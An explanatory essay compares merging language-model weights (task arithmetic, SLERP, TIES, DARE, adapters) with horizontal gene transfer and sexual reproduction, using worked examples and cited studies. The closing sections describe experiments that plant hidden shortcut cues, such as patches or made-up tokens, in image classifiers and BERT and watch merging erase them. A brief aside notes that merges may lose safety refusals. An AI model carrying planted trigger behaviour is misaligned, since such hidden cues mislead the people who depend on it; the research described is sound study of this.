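# Model merging as an analogue of horizontal gene transfer

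## How model weights are copied, fine-tuned and merged

Model merging combines two or more neural networks into a new one by arithmetic on their stored numbers, with no further training. For example, merging a language model that is good at mathematics with one that follows instructions well often produces a single model with a good part of both skills. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, contrast merging with an ensemble, in which several models run side by side and a program pools their answers. A merged model takes no more computation to run than any one of its parents.

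Many developers publish their models, so merging can also move a trait between models that different people made for different purposes. Similarly, bacteria can take up genes from organisms that are not their parents, which biologists call horizontal gene transfer. How far the comparison holds depends on what a merge copies and how the arithmetic changes it.

### Weights, base models, fine-tunes and adapters

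A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters, and training adjusts them in small steps to improve the outputs. A language model's weights contain what it has learned. Openly published language models typically have between one billion and about seventy billion weights, according to *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024). After training, the weights are an ordinary but very large file, and copying that file copies the whole model.

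Training from scratch is expensive, so most developers start from a model someone else has trained. A base model is a trained network from which later models descend. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further on new data, such as medical papers or sample conversations. It usually has the same number of weights as its base, in the same arrangement, and most of them barely change. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that ordinary fine-tuning typically changes a weight by no more than 0.002.

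An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour and that a user can remove. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common design. Training leaves the base weights unchanged and, for a large matrix of them, adjusts two thin matrices instead. The product of the thin matrices has the same shape as the large one, and the model runs on the sum. In GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, a square matrix 12,288 weights wide holds about 151 million weights, while two thin matrices of width four hold 98,304 in total. For the whole model, the file saved after fine-tuning shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can add the product to the base weights and either leave it there or subtract it later to recover the originals.

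Copying, fine-tuning and merging a model all require its weights. Users can reach a closed model only through a chatbot or a programming interface, and the company keeps the weights. Anyone can download an open model's weights, train them further or combine them with another model's, and publish the result for others to build on. People share these models mainly through Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets.

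### The task vector and the merge formula

Subtracting each weight of a base model from the corresponding weight of its fine-tuned version gives the change made by fine-tuning. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) named this difference a task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. An adapter of the kind just described is a compressed task vector, since the product of its two thin blocks is the change it adds to the base.

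To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model has only two weights, with values (1.0, 2.0) in the base, (1.4, 2.0) in fine-tune A and (0.9, 2.6) in fine-tune B. Training A raised the first weight by 0.4 and left the second unchanged, so A's task vector is (0.4, 0). B's task vector is (−0.1, 0.6). The two fine-tunes change the first weight in opposite directions, and only B changes the second.

Most merging methods are versions of one formula:

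merged weights = base + the sum, over all fine-tunes, of (merge coefficient × processed task vector)

The merge coefficient is the number that multiplies a task vector before it is added to the base model, and it sets how strongly that fine-tune affects the merged model. "Processed" refers to whatever the method does to the task vectors beforehand, if anything.

Song and Zheng explain that adding such differences can yield a working model because fine-tunes of one base stay close together, in a region where the loss (the error that training reduces) is low throughout, so points between them also work. The shared base also keeps corresponding weights in corresponding roles. Models trained separately from random starting points lack this alignment, and a plain average of them usually fails. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, offers a complementary explanation in which a task vector approximates,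 under certain assumptions, the direction in which training on that task would move the base. Adding two task vectors then resembles a step of training on both tasks at once.

### Five methods

Linear averaging takes the mean of each weight across the parents. In the example it gives (1.15, 2.3). In the formula, each task vector is unprocessed and has a coefficient of one half, so B's change of 0.6 to the second weight becomes 0.3. A developer can also favour one parent, for example with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3.

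Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, starts from a geometrical complaint about averaging. If one pictures each parent's weights as an arrow from the origin, the average lies on the straight line between the two tips, and that line cuts inside the arc that joins them. The averaged arrow therefore comes out too short. SLERP follows the arc. For an angle Ω between the parents and a share t for parent B, it computes

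sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin(Ω) × A + sin(tΩ) / sin(Ω) × B

In the example, the angle is about 16 degrees, both multipliers at the halfway point are about 0.505, and the result is (1.16, 2.32). The arrow's length is 2.60, compared with 2.57 for the plain average. Song and Zheng describe the length as constant along the path, but this is strictly true only when both parents have the same length, and here their lengths are 2.44 and 2.75. SLERP also doesn't quite fit the general formula, because its two multipliers add up to slightly more than one and so enlarge the base itself by about one per cent. These differences matter less the closer the parents are in direction. Standard SLERP merges only two models at a time.

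Task arithmetic, the method of Ilharco and colleagues, applies the formula to unprocessed task vectors and leaves the coefficient open. A coefficient of 0.5 on both vectors gives the average of A and B. A coefficient of 1 gives (1.3, 2.6), because B's change to the second weight is applied in full, while on the first weight B's −0.1 still offsets part of A's 0.4. Ilharco and colleagues chose the coefficient by testing values on data held back from training. For pairs of image-recognition tasks, the merged model kept on average 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of the two specialists. The best model merged from all eight tasks kept 91.2 per cent. A negative coefficient reduces a behaviour. Subtracting the task vector of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on toxic comments lowered the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent.

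"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" also tested the approach on models trained by other people, which is closer to how merging happens in public repositories. For each of four language tasks, the researchers searched 427 compatible models on Hugging Face for the one whose task vector most improved their own fine-tuned model. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6, so the other models did contain something useful, but it added little when the recipient had already been trained on the task.

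TIES deals with the collision on the first weight. The name stands for "trim, elect sign and merge", and Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, set out three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest entries (by default the top 20 per cent) and set the rest to zero. Yadav and colleagues found that a model restored from that fifth alone performed about as well as the full fine-tune.
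2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the surviving entries of all task vectors. The sign of the total is the direction in which the merged weight may move.
3. Average the entries that agree. Take the mean of the entries with the elected sign, ignoring zeros and entries of the opposite sign, then multiply by the coefficient and add the result to the base.

With nothing trimmed and a coefficient of 1, the entries for the first weight are 0.4 and −0.1. Their sum is positive, so TIES elects the positive sign, drops B's entry and averages what remains, which gives 0.4. For the second weight, A's entry is zero and is not counted, so the mean is B's 0.6. The merge is (1.4, 2.6), and each weight has the value it had in one of the parents. TIES elects the sign with the larger total change, so one fine-tune with a large change can outweigh two with small ones, although accounts of the method often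 describe this step as a majority vote.

| Method | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tune A | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tune B | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Linear average | 1.15 | 2.3 |
| SLERP, halfway | 1.16 | 2.32 |
| Task arithmetic, coefficient 1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| TIES, no trimming, coefficient 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

TIES has a moderate advantage on real models. When Yadav and colleagues tuned the settings on validation data, TIES beat task arithmetic in all five of their comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. With default settings it lost one comparison, scoring 69.7 against 73.2 on T5-base, a small language model. Separate fine-tunes of that model averaged 82.8, well above the score from either merging method.

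DARE, short for "drop and rescale", sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p, the drop rate, and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. If p = 0.5 and B's task vector is (−0.1, 0.6), one draw might give (0, 1.2) and another (−0.2, 0), but the mean over all possible draws is still (−0.1, 0.6). Yu and colleagues, who devised the method, show that the expected output of a layer therefore stays the same, though in a model with two weights a single draw could be far off. In large models, however, they could drop 90 per cent of the entries without much harm, and up to 99 per cent in a model with 70 billion weights. Without rescaling, performance already suffered noticeably at a drop rate of 30 or 40 per cent.

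A developer applies DARE to each task vector, in the hope that sparse vectors will interfere with each other less often, and then merges the vectors by task arithmetic or TIES. Long further training on large amounts of text can shift weights by around 0.03 instead of 0.002, and DARE stopped working on models with shifts that large.

### Who merges models, and with what

The standard tool for merging models is MergeKit, an open-source program from the American company Arcee. The user writes a short recipe that lists the source models, the method and the coefficients. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), MergeKit then loads the models, matches blocks of weights by name and applies the chosen rule. It needs only a few blocks in memory at a time, so it can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. Goddard and colleagues reported in 2024 that users had already merged thousands of models with it.

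MergeKit also has a "passthrough" method, which stacks unchanged layers from different parent models instead of blending the parents' weights. Hobbyists call the results "frankenmerges", and one of them, Goliath-120b, became popular. Researchers still use the method. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) joined layers of a base model to layers of its aligned version, which its maker had trained to act as an assistant. It did this for both Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

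In their own demonstration of an ordinary merge, Goddard and colleagues combined two models descended from the same base. The donor (the model that supplies a trait) was Meditron-7B, which other researchers had trained on medical texts, and the recipient was the chat version of Llama 2. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the chat model scored 35.9, Meditron 38.4 and their SLERP merge 39.2. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the merge scored 48.0, the chat model 46.4 and Meditron 33.1. Plain averaging did about as well as SLERP. Goddard and colleagues write that every merge beat Meditron on the medical tests, but in their table a merge by DARE and TIES scored 36.4 on the licensing questions, below Meditron. None of the tests measured whether the merged models still refused harmful requests as the chat model did.

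People used to choose merging coefficients by trial and error, which software can now automate. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) presents a library built on MergeKit that generates many recipes, scores the resulting models, and recombines the best recipes over several rounds. It uses biological terms such as "genotype" and "fitness", but the genotype is the list of recipe settings, not the weights.

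In 2026, it is harder to tell how common merges are than how common derived models are. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than two million public models in March, with over 113,000 derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. By August, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, the Qwen figure was 151,448 and growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day. Alibaba's own count, reported by Fortune (2026) the same month, was above 300,000. These totals don't separate merges from other derivatives, although the platform lets developers label them differently, as *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) shows. Minut and colleagues put merges at about 30 per cent of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in 2025. The share among all published models is probably lower, because a leaderboard attracts people who want high scores, and merging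 takes little compute to produce them. There are many models to merge. Public fine-tunes of language models are commonly adapters for a few popular bases, and *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026) cites the wish to combine them as a motive for merging research.

### Vertical, oblique and horizontal transmission

In *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), the population geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman distinguished three ways a person can acquire a trait such as a language or a custom. Vertical transmission runs from parent to offspring. Oblique transmission runs from other members of the parents' generation, such as teachers. Horizontal transmission runs between members of the same generation. Fine-tuning is vertical, since the new model starts with everything its base had. Merging a medical fine-tune into a chat fine-tune of the same base is horizontal,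 because the medical skill passes between siblings. If the skill came from a sibling of the base, the transmission would be oblique. But published models have no regular generations, and a developer can merge this week's release with one from two years ago. It therefore makes sense to use "horizontal" for models in the wider sense biologists use for genes, meaning any transfer between individuals or lineages that are not parent and offspring.

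## Whether merging resembles gene transfer, sex or hybridisation

In horizontal gene transfer, a cell takes in DNA from an organism that is not its parent, keeps some of it, and passes it on to its descendants. Biologists know it best from bacteria, where antibiotic resistance often spreads this way. LMU Munich's *How bacteria domesticate foreign DNA* (2026) describes the process as a quick way for microbes to gain new traits, though one with risks for the cell.

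Like horizontal gene transfer, merging brings a trait from one lineage into another. But a merge has two or more parents and produces a new file, so most researchers who have looked for a biological comparison have compared it to sexual reproduction.

### How genes move between bacteria

DNA reaches a bacterium by three main routes:

- Transformation: the cell takes up loose DNA from its surroundings, much of it left behind by dead cells.
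- Conjugation: a donor cell attaches to a recipient and sends across a copy of some of its DNA. This is usually a plasmid, a ring of DNA separate from the chromosome.
- Transduction: a virus that multiplied in one bacterium accidentally carries a piece of that cell's DNA into the next.

Bacterial gene transfer usually moves a small amount of DNA. P1, a virus that geneticists use for transduction, holds about 100,000 base pairs (letters of DNA), roughly 2 per cent of the *E. coli* chromosome. Conjugation can in principle move a whole chromosome, but in *E. coli* this takes about 100 minutes and the cells nearly always separate sooner.

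The new DNA must then survive cell division. A plasmid copies itself and can stay separate, but most other DNA has to join the chromosome. If it closely matches a stretch of the chromosome, the cell's enzymes can exchange one for the other. It can also insert itself without replacing anything. *The Turbulent Network Dynamics of Microbial Evolution* describes both outcomes, with a working copy replacing a damaged gene in the first and the cell gaining a gene it did not have in the second.

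Horizontal gene transfer is separate from reproduction in bacteria. A bacterium reproduces by dividing in two, but it can receive foreign DNA at any time between divisions. The transfer leaves the same cell with slightly different DNA.

### Sex and hybridisation on the same criteria

In animals and plants, sex ties the mixing of genes to reproduction. Each parent first exchanges segments between its own paired chromosomes, a step called recombination, and then puts half of its genome into an egg or sperm. The egg and sperm fuse, and a new individual develops. Hybridisation is sexual reproduction between different species or clearly distinct populations. A mule, for example, has one set of chromosomes from a horse and one from a donkey. Some plant hybrids keep the complete genomes of both parents, and bread wheat descends from such hybrids.

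| Criterion | Horizontal gene transfer in bacteria | Sexual reproduction | Hybridisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | One donor and one recipient | Two parents | Two parents |
| Share of the genome moved | Usually a few per cent or less | Half from each parent | Half from each parent, or both genomes whole in some plants |
| Does a recipient keep its identity? | Yes | There is no recipient | There is no recipient |
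| Does a new individual result? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How related the partners are | Sometimes very distantly | Same species | Different species or populations, usually close ones |

These processes differ more in mechanism than in what they do for a population. In a small population that reproduces only by copying itself, harmful mutations pile up because no lineage can get back a working gene it has lost, a process called Muller's ratchet. According to *The Turbulent Network Dynamics of Microbial Evolution*, gene transfer protects bacteria from the ratchet just as sex protects animals and plants. We therefore can't tell from a benefit of combining genes which of the two processes produced it.

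### Why most researchers compare merging to sex

In a footnote to their study of Hugging Face, and again briefly in the discussion, Laufer and colleagues suggest that merging can be seen as sexual reproduction, though possibly with more than two parents. They draw the comparison because a merge has several parents, while a fine-tune has one. They didn't test it, as they left merges out of their genetic analysis, partly because merges were much rarer than other kinds of derived model. The "DNA" in that analysis was the text that describes a model on the website, such as its licence, languages and task, and they did not examine the weights.

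The biologist Giorgio Gilestro develops the idea much further in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026). Gilestro pairs merging with "recombination / sexual reproduction" in a table of equivalents, and treats a merge of two diverged lineages as a hybrid and training a new model on a single parent's output as asexual reproduction. Gilestro describes both merging and single-parent training as vertical transmission, because information passes from one generation of models to the next.

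Gilestro also tested the prediction that merging would show the Fisher–Muller effect. In an asexual population, two useful variants that arise in different individuals compete, and one is eventually lost, but recombination can bring both into one descendant. Gilestro trained three adapters on one base, for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, and merged them. With a base of half a billion weights, the merge scored 0.65 overall and the best specialist 0.59. With seven billion weights, the scores were 0.87 and 0.81. Both results come from an easier set of tasks, and on a harder set a plain average did no better than the best specialist. The experiment shows that merging can combine skills from separate lineages, as recombination does. Gene transfer can also combine variants from separate lineages, so the result doesn't favour sex over gene transfer as the analogy.

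A third group, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), compare merging to plant breeding in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*. They illustrate merging with wheat, whose offspring combine genetic material from both parents. Their method repeatedly selects good models, merges them and adds the new models to the pool. In an appendix, they compare this process to breeding a tall plant that also bears plenty of fruit.

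They also introduced a measure of "model kinship", which is the similarity between two models' task vectors. One version is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For fine-tunes A and B in the earlier example, with task vectors (0.4, 0) and (−0.1, 0.6), it comes to

(0.4 × −0.1 + 0 × 0.6) / (0.40 × 0.61) ≈ −0.16

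Kinship in biology is the probability that genes drawn from two individuals are copies of one ancestral gene, so it can't be negative. Model kinship instead measures how alike two models are. Hu, Yao and colleagues compared three fine-tunes of the open model Mistral-7B. The three were siblings by ancestry, but their pairwise kinship scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.05. Gilestro found that adapters trained on the same prompts tend to have similar weight changes, so a high score may reflect shared training data as much as shared parents. Model kinship can still help a developer choose which models to merge, but it is a poor measure of how closely they are related in the biological sense.

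### Who compares model weights to transferred genes

Nobody appears to have developed the comparison between merging weights and gene transfer in detail. The closest use of it is in a paper on "evolvable AI" that Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published in PNAS in April 2026. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that they list adapters, merges and inherited weights among the ways AI systems could preserve and recombine useful changes. The news report mentions gene transfer in bacteria only later, after discussing language models' access to public code.

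Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* links the comparison more clearly to code. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by copying genes that quite different lineages have already evolved, without waiting for the right mutation. Similarly, a language model might work out which function it needs, find code for it and incorporate it.

The same reasoning applies fairly well to merging. A developer who wants a chat model with medical knowledge can take the knowledge from a published medical model and skip the training. However, programmers write code in separate parts, so a function can often move to another program unchanged, whereas the weights behind a medical skill have no such boundaries. A task vector contains every change made by fine-tuning, including those unrelated to medicine.

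### Five ways to pass on a trait

An equal average of two fine-tunes is close to sexual reproduction. Neither parent is more clearly the recipient, each contributes half of its fine-tuning change, and the result is a new model. If the two lineages have diverged far, "hybrid" is a reasonable word for it. One difference is that a child gets each gene whole from one parent or the other, while an averaged weight lies between the parents' values.

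The share of the genome is harder to compare, because in merging it may be anything from the whole model to a tiny fraction of it, depending on whether one counts the weights involved, the weights that change or the information needed to describe the change. An average draws on every weight of both parents, which seems far more than gene transfer ever moves, but fine-tunes of one base are nearly identical to begin with, and only their differences matter. Yu and colleagues found with DARE that even most of a task vector is dispensable. An adapter for GPT-3 can be a ten-thousandth of the size of the full model, although adding it to the base changes every weight in the blocks it applies to.

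Suppose instead that a developer has an aligned model, trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and wants to add some medical skill. If A is the aligned model and B the medical one, adding B's task vector to A with a coefficient of 0.2 gives

(1.4, 2.0) + 0.2 × (−0.1, 0.6) = (1.38, 2.12)

The result is very close to A, and there is an obvious donor and recipient, which suggests gene transfer. Machine learning has a similar distinction. In the lecture slides *Model Merging & Patching*, Shenaj (2026) separates merging, which combines several models, from patching, which modifies one model to fix or extend its behaviour, and notes that task vectors can be used for either.

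The merging formula has no point at which gene transfer ends and sex begins. With a coefficient of 1 for A and 0.2 for B, A looks like the recipient. With 0.5 for each, neither does. With 0.2 for A and 1 for B, the merge is (0.98, 2.6), close to B, and A is now the donor. The developer runs the same program in all three cases and changes only the two coefficients.

An adapter that a user attaches and later removes fits gene transfer best, and resembles a plasmid. Plasmids generally carry genes that a bacterium can live without, such as those for antibiotic resistance, according to LIDo, a doctoral training programme in London. A cell can gain a plasmid and later lose it. Jordt, Top and Kerr explain in *Horizontal Transfer, Coevolution and the Emergence of Multi-Drug Resistance* that plasmids "break a fundamental rule of inheritance", because most genes pass only from parent to offspring.

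*Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a system that attaches and removes adapters at runtime while one frozen base model stays loaded. For each task, the software picks an adapter from a library that holds one per skill. The tests covered 21 skills and 210 tasks. The base remains the same model throughout, so the recipient keeps its identity and no new individual results. Merging an adapter permanently into the weights also has a bacterial precedent, since some plasmids can insert themselves into the chromosome and later come out again.

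A plasmid copies itself, and many plasmids carry the genes for their own transfer to other cells. An adapter does neither, so a person or a program has to copy it. Some plasmids also spread between distantly related bacteria, while an adapter is normally tied to the base model it came from. In *From LoRA to Language* (2026), researchers trained an adapter for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to play a text game about household tasks, but could not attach it to any of the other models they tried.

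A developer can also build a model from layers of several others. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2025), Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, a Japanese company, used the same kind of evolutionary search as Mergenetic to find merging recipes. According to *Evolutionary Model Merge*, a summary of the work, the search covered two kinds of recipe. One set the mixing coefficients for the weights, and the other set a route through the layers of different models, so that data might pass through several layers of one model and then continue in another. The method produced a Japanese language model that could reason about mathematics. Its parents were all fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, although the summary calls them unrelated.

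A layer on such a route keeps its original weights, so it resembles a gene more than an averaged weight does. Averaging only adjusts weights the model already has, whereas stacking layers can make the new model larger than its parents, just as bacteria can gain genes as well as replace them. But if several models each supply many layers, none of them is an obvious recipient, and the result looks more like a new individual with a mosaic genome.

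The word "evolutionary" in Akiba's title describes how the software searched for recipes, so it doesn't show which biological process merging resembles. Sakana AI also uses the biological analogy more broadly. Its *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, about a later project, compares specialised models to organisms that "compete, cooperate, and combine their traits". That description would suit sex or gene transfer equally well.

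Finally, a developer can train one model on text written by another. No weights move, so the two models don't need the same internal structure. This is a large practical difference from merging. *LS-Merge* (Soro, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing merging methods typically assume matching architectures or sizes, and proposes translating the weights into a common compressed form first to get round this.

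Gilestro counts training on outputs as inheritance and has a mathematical reason for it. In the simplest case, a child model learns only from n samples of its parent's output and reproduces the frequencies it finds there. This is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, geneticists' standard model of how variants spread or vanish by chance. If diversity H is the probability that two samples differ, its expected value after t generations is

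H(t) = H(0) × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 200 samples per generation, about 95 per cent of the diversity remains after ten generations and 61 per cent after a hundred.

This comparison works well for a model that learns everything from one parent. It works less well when a developer trains an existing model further on the output of an unrelated one, because the student keeps the weights it inherited from its own base and gains one more skill. Teaching seems a better comparison for that case, and Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's categories of cultural transmission already include it.

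*From LoRA to Language* also describes written instructions for the household game that other models could use without any training, even though the adapter did not fit them. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 41 to 45 per cent of games when given instructions tuned for the Qwen model. Part of the benefit came from teaching the models to write valid commands. Instructions produced without the adapter transferred just as well, so the document alone was enough to transfer the skill.

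### What counts as the individual

Adding an adapter is easy to classify as gene transfer because the base model stays intact. An ordinary merge resembles gene transfer rather than sex if the recipient still exists afterwards, but that can't be determined from the weights alone.

One can argue that merging doesn't resemble horizontal gene transfer. MergeKit reads two or more model files and writes a new one, leaving the parents unchanged and still usable. On this view, the merged model is the parents' offspring, so the transmission is vertical, even for the low-weight merge at (1.38, 2.12).

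But suppose a company adds a small part of a medical model's task vector to its chat assistant and releases the result as the next version under the same name. Users would say that the assistant had learned some medicine. On this view, the individual is the assistant, which persists from version to version. It has acquired a trait from a model that is not its parent, so the merge is horizontal transfer, even though the file contains the same numbers.

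A bacterium that receives a plasmid keeps its membrane and nearly all its contents, so people rarely question whether it is the same cell. A model file has no comparable body that stays the same when its weights change. If every new set of weights is a new individual, then every merge is reproduction, but so is every fine-tune or small correction. Horizontal transfer between models would then be impossible almost by definition, except through adapters that remain separate. This standard seems too strict, because it would rule out the comparison without examining how traits spread.

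Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines AI devices that people pass on to their children. A device reproduces when its algorithms move to the child's device. If the device is the individual, installing merged weights on a device already in use changes an existing individual rather than creating a new one.

Gilestro's experiments can be interpreted as either sex or horizontal gene transfer. In one, three lineages of language models each learned a new skill in every generation and could merge with a partner. The merged model became the next member of its lineage, and three lineages remained at the end. Gilestro calls these events recombination between parents, but one could just as accurately say that a continuing lineage took in skills from a neighbour.

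Biology has a similar ambiguity at the level of species. If two species hybridise and the hybrids then breed with one of them for many generations, a little foreign DNA can remain in that species. Geneticists call this introgression. This is why people whose ancestors lived outside Africa have around 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. Every step was ordinary sexual reproduction, but over the whole period one lineage kept its identity and acquired a small amount of DNA from another. An assistant that receives a small merge with each new version is in a similar position.

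It is more useful to define the individual than to argue about which label fits merging. If the individual is a single file, an ordinary merge is inheritance from several parents. If it is a lineage or a product that continues through many files, a merge into it can be horizontal, and the comparison with gene transfer is best when the merging coefficient is small and one model clearly dominates. An equal average has no recipient under either definition. The lineage is the more natural unit for most questions about how traits spread between openly published models, because developers want to know whether a trait that began in one family of models can end up in another.

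### Where biology has no counterpart

Some features of merging fit none of the three processes, such as the developer's choice of mixing ratio. Sexual reproduction fixes each parent's contribution at about half, and a plant breeder who wants less of one parent has to cross the offspring back to the other for several generations. In the experiment with three lineages, Gilestro's software tried ratios of 50:50, 30:70 and 70:30 and kept whichever scored best on a small set of test questions.

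A merge can also have any number of parents at once. A bacterium may collect genes from many donors over its lifetime, but normally from one at a time. Ilharco and colleagues merged eight fine-tunes in a single step. To cover such cases, Hu, Yao and colleagues define the kinship of a group as the average kinship of all its pairs, which for eight models means 28 comparisons.

Ilharco and colleagues used negative coefficients to make a model less toxic. Organisms can lose genes or switch them off, but no organism inherits the reverse of what another has. A model with a negative coefficient is still a parent in a sense, since the merge depends on its weights.

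Merging also passes on what a model has learned, because fine-tuning stores new skills in the same weights that are merged. In biology, the skills a parent learns do not enter its genes, which is why biologists rejected Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that offspring inherit characteristics their parents acquired during life.

Deliberate design has a partial counterpart in breeding. Breeders and people who merge models both choose the parents and keep the best offspring, though merging is much faster. Neither can usually predict exactly what the offspring will be like from its genome or weights, so they have to test it. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that this makes even human-controlled "breeding" of AI systems risky, because developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and such tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic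 failure.

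## What happens to a trait that only one parent has

Averaging a medical model and a chat model equally keeps only half the change that medical training made. Charles Darwin's theory of evolution faced a similar problem in the 1860s, when many naturalists assumed that offspring were an average of their parents.

### Jenkin's objection and Mendel's answer

In an 1867 review of Darwin's *The Origin of Species*, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin considered a single animal born with a useful new feature. He imagined a species in which a million animals are born and ten thousand survive to breed, so an ordinary animal has a 1 in 100 chance. An animal with twice that chance would still usually die before breeding. If it survived, it would almost certainly mate with an ordinary animal, and Jenkin took their offspring to be halfway between the two. The offspring would have half the advantage and the next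 generation a quarter, and the advantage would soon be too small to matter.

Biologists now call this assumption blending inheritance. In *The Nature of Inheritance*, a chapter of a 1930 book, Ronald Fisher worked out its effect on a population. If two parents differ from the species average by x and y, their offspring differs from it by (x + y)/2. With random mating, the variance (the mean of the squared differences) therefore halves each generation. Less than a thousandth of the original variance would remain after ten generations, so a species could stay varied only if nearly every animal had new mutations.

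Jenkin's figures also contain a mistake. Ten thousand breeding animals make five thousand couples, and each couple needs 200 offspring to produce the next million, but Jenkin gave the gifted animal only 100. With 200, its descendants double in number each time their advantage halves, so the trait spreads thinly through the population without its total amount falling.

Gregor Mendel's experiments on pea plants, reported in 1865 but overlooked until about 1900, provided a better answer. Parents pass on each gene whole or not at all, which is known as particulate inheritance. A parent with one copy of a gene passes it undiluted to about half of its offspring. Fisher showed that under particulate inheritance, variation has no built-in tendency to shrink. Chance alone would halve it, but this would take about 1.4n generations in a population of n breeding individuals, or 1.4 million generations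 for a million animals.

Jenkin wrote that if all the descendants kept the new feature at full strength, they would soon replace the old species, but he thought such inheritance was contrary to ordinary experience.

### The same arithmetic in merging

If a developer merges N fine-tunes with a coefficient of 1/N each, and only one of them changed a particular weight, the merged model gets 1/N of that change. In the earlier example, only fine-tune B changed the second weight, by 0.6. Merging B equally with one other model leaves a change of 0.3, and merging it equally with nine others leaves 0.06.

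Repeated merging has the same effect. If the developer merges B equally with three models that lack the change, one after another, the change halves each time, from 0.6 to 0.3, 0.15 and then 0.075. The final value is one eighth of the original, the fraction that Jenkin calculated for the third generation.

The dilution comes from the coefficients, so a developer can avoid it. Setting the coefficient to 1 on every task vector adds B's change in full. It also adds every other change in full, including the ones that conflict, and the merged weights may end up further from the base than any parent's.

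*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls the loss "signal dilution" and tests how much it matters. It uses three models that other researchers had made from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. One model specialised in coding, one in using software tools and one in remembering long texts. Changes to weights that neither of the other models had altered made up 47.5 per cent of all training changes in the memory model, 40.8 per cent in the tool model and 6.3 per cent in the coding model.

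Yuan and colleagues then added only one model's unshared changes to the base. This clearly improved the matching skill and barely harmed the other two. When they cut the same changes to a third of their size, as averaging three models would, performance on the matching skill dropped sharply.

### Why behaviour does not shrink in proportion

Reducing a weight change to a third does not necessarily reduce the resulting skill to a third. In the same study, the memory model averaged 78.9 on four memory tests, and its base averaged 58.6. On four tool-use tests, the tool model averaged 73.6 and the base 55.2. A merge of all three specialists by task arithmetic kept 62 per cent of the memory gain but only 35 per cent of the tool-use gain. On each set of tests, the other two specialists did no better than the base, so each skill came from only one specialist. Yet according to Yuan and colleagues,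 merging had reduced the unshared changes behind both skills by the same factor.

The reason is that a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. *Deep Model Fusion* (2023), a survey, gives the formulas for averaging outputs and for averaging weights. For two models with weights W₁ and W₂ and an input x, they are

average of the outputs = (f(x, W₁) + f(x, W₂)) / 2

output of the averaged weights = f(x, (W₁ + W₂) / 2)

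Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights in a row, both 0 in the base and 1 in the fine-tune. For an input of 1, the base outputs 0 and the fine-tune outputs 1, so the average of their outputs is 0.5. A model with the averaged weights outputs 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With ten such weights in a row, it would output about 0.001.

Real networks are much less extreme than this, partly because fine-tuning makes small changes to weights that already work. *Model soups* (2022) derives an approximation for the difference between averaging weights and averaging outputs. One term always favours averaging outputs, but it is small when the parents are similar or the merged model is confident in its predictions.

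If a model always gives the answer with the highest score, a weakened behaviour can remain fully visible while the answer it produces still scores highest, then disappear if it is weakened slightly more.

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, found a sudden loss of this kind in image classifiers. They trained two copies of one network on photographs from 100 classes. Half of the training images for one copy had a small coloured patch in a corner that gave away the class. For the other copy, the patch was black-and-white noise. Each copy learned its own cue, reaching over 98.5 per cent accuracy when the cue was present. As the researchers gradually moved the weights from one copy to the other, use of each cue fell abruptly, while accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed about the same. When both parents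 had learned the same cue, the merged models largely kept it. These results are averages over three training runs.

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, had found much the same in BERT, a small language model, which they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added made-up tokens to some reviews so that each model could learn a shortcut, such as classifying a review by which of two tokens came first. An equal average of two models with different shortcuts lost both shortcuts but could still classify reviews. An average of six models, each with its own shortcut, lost nearly all of the shortcuts and classified ordinary reviews slightly better than its parents did.

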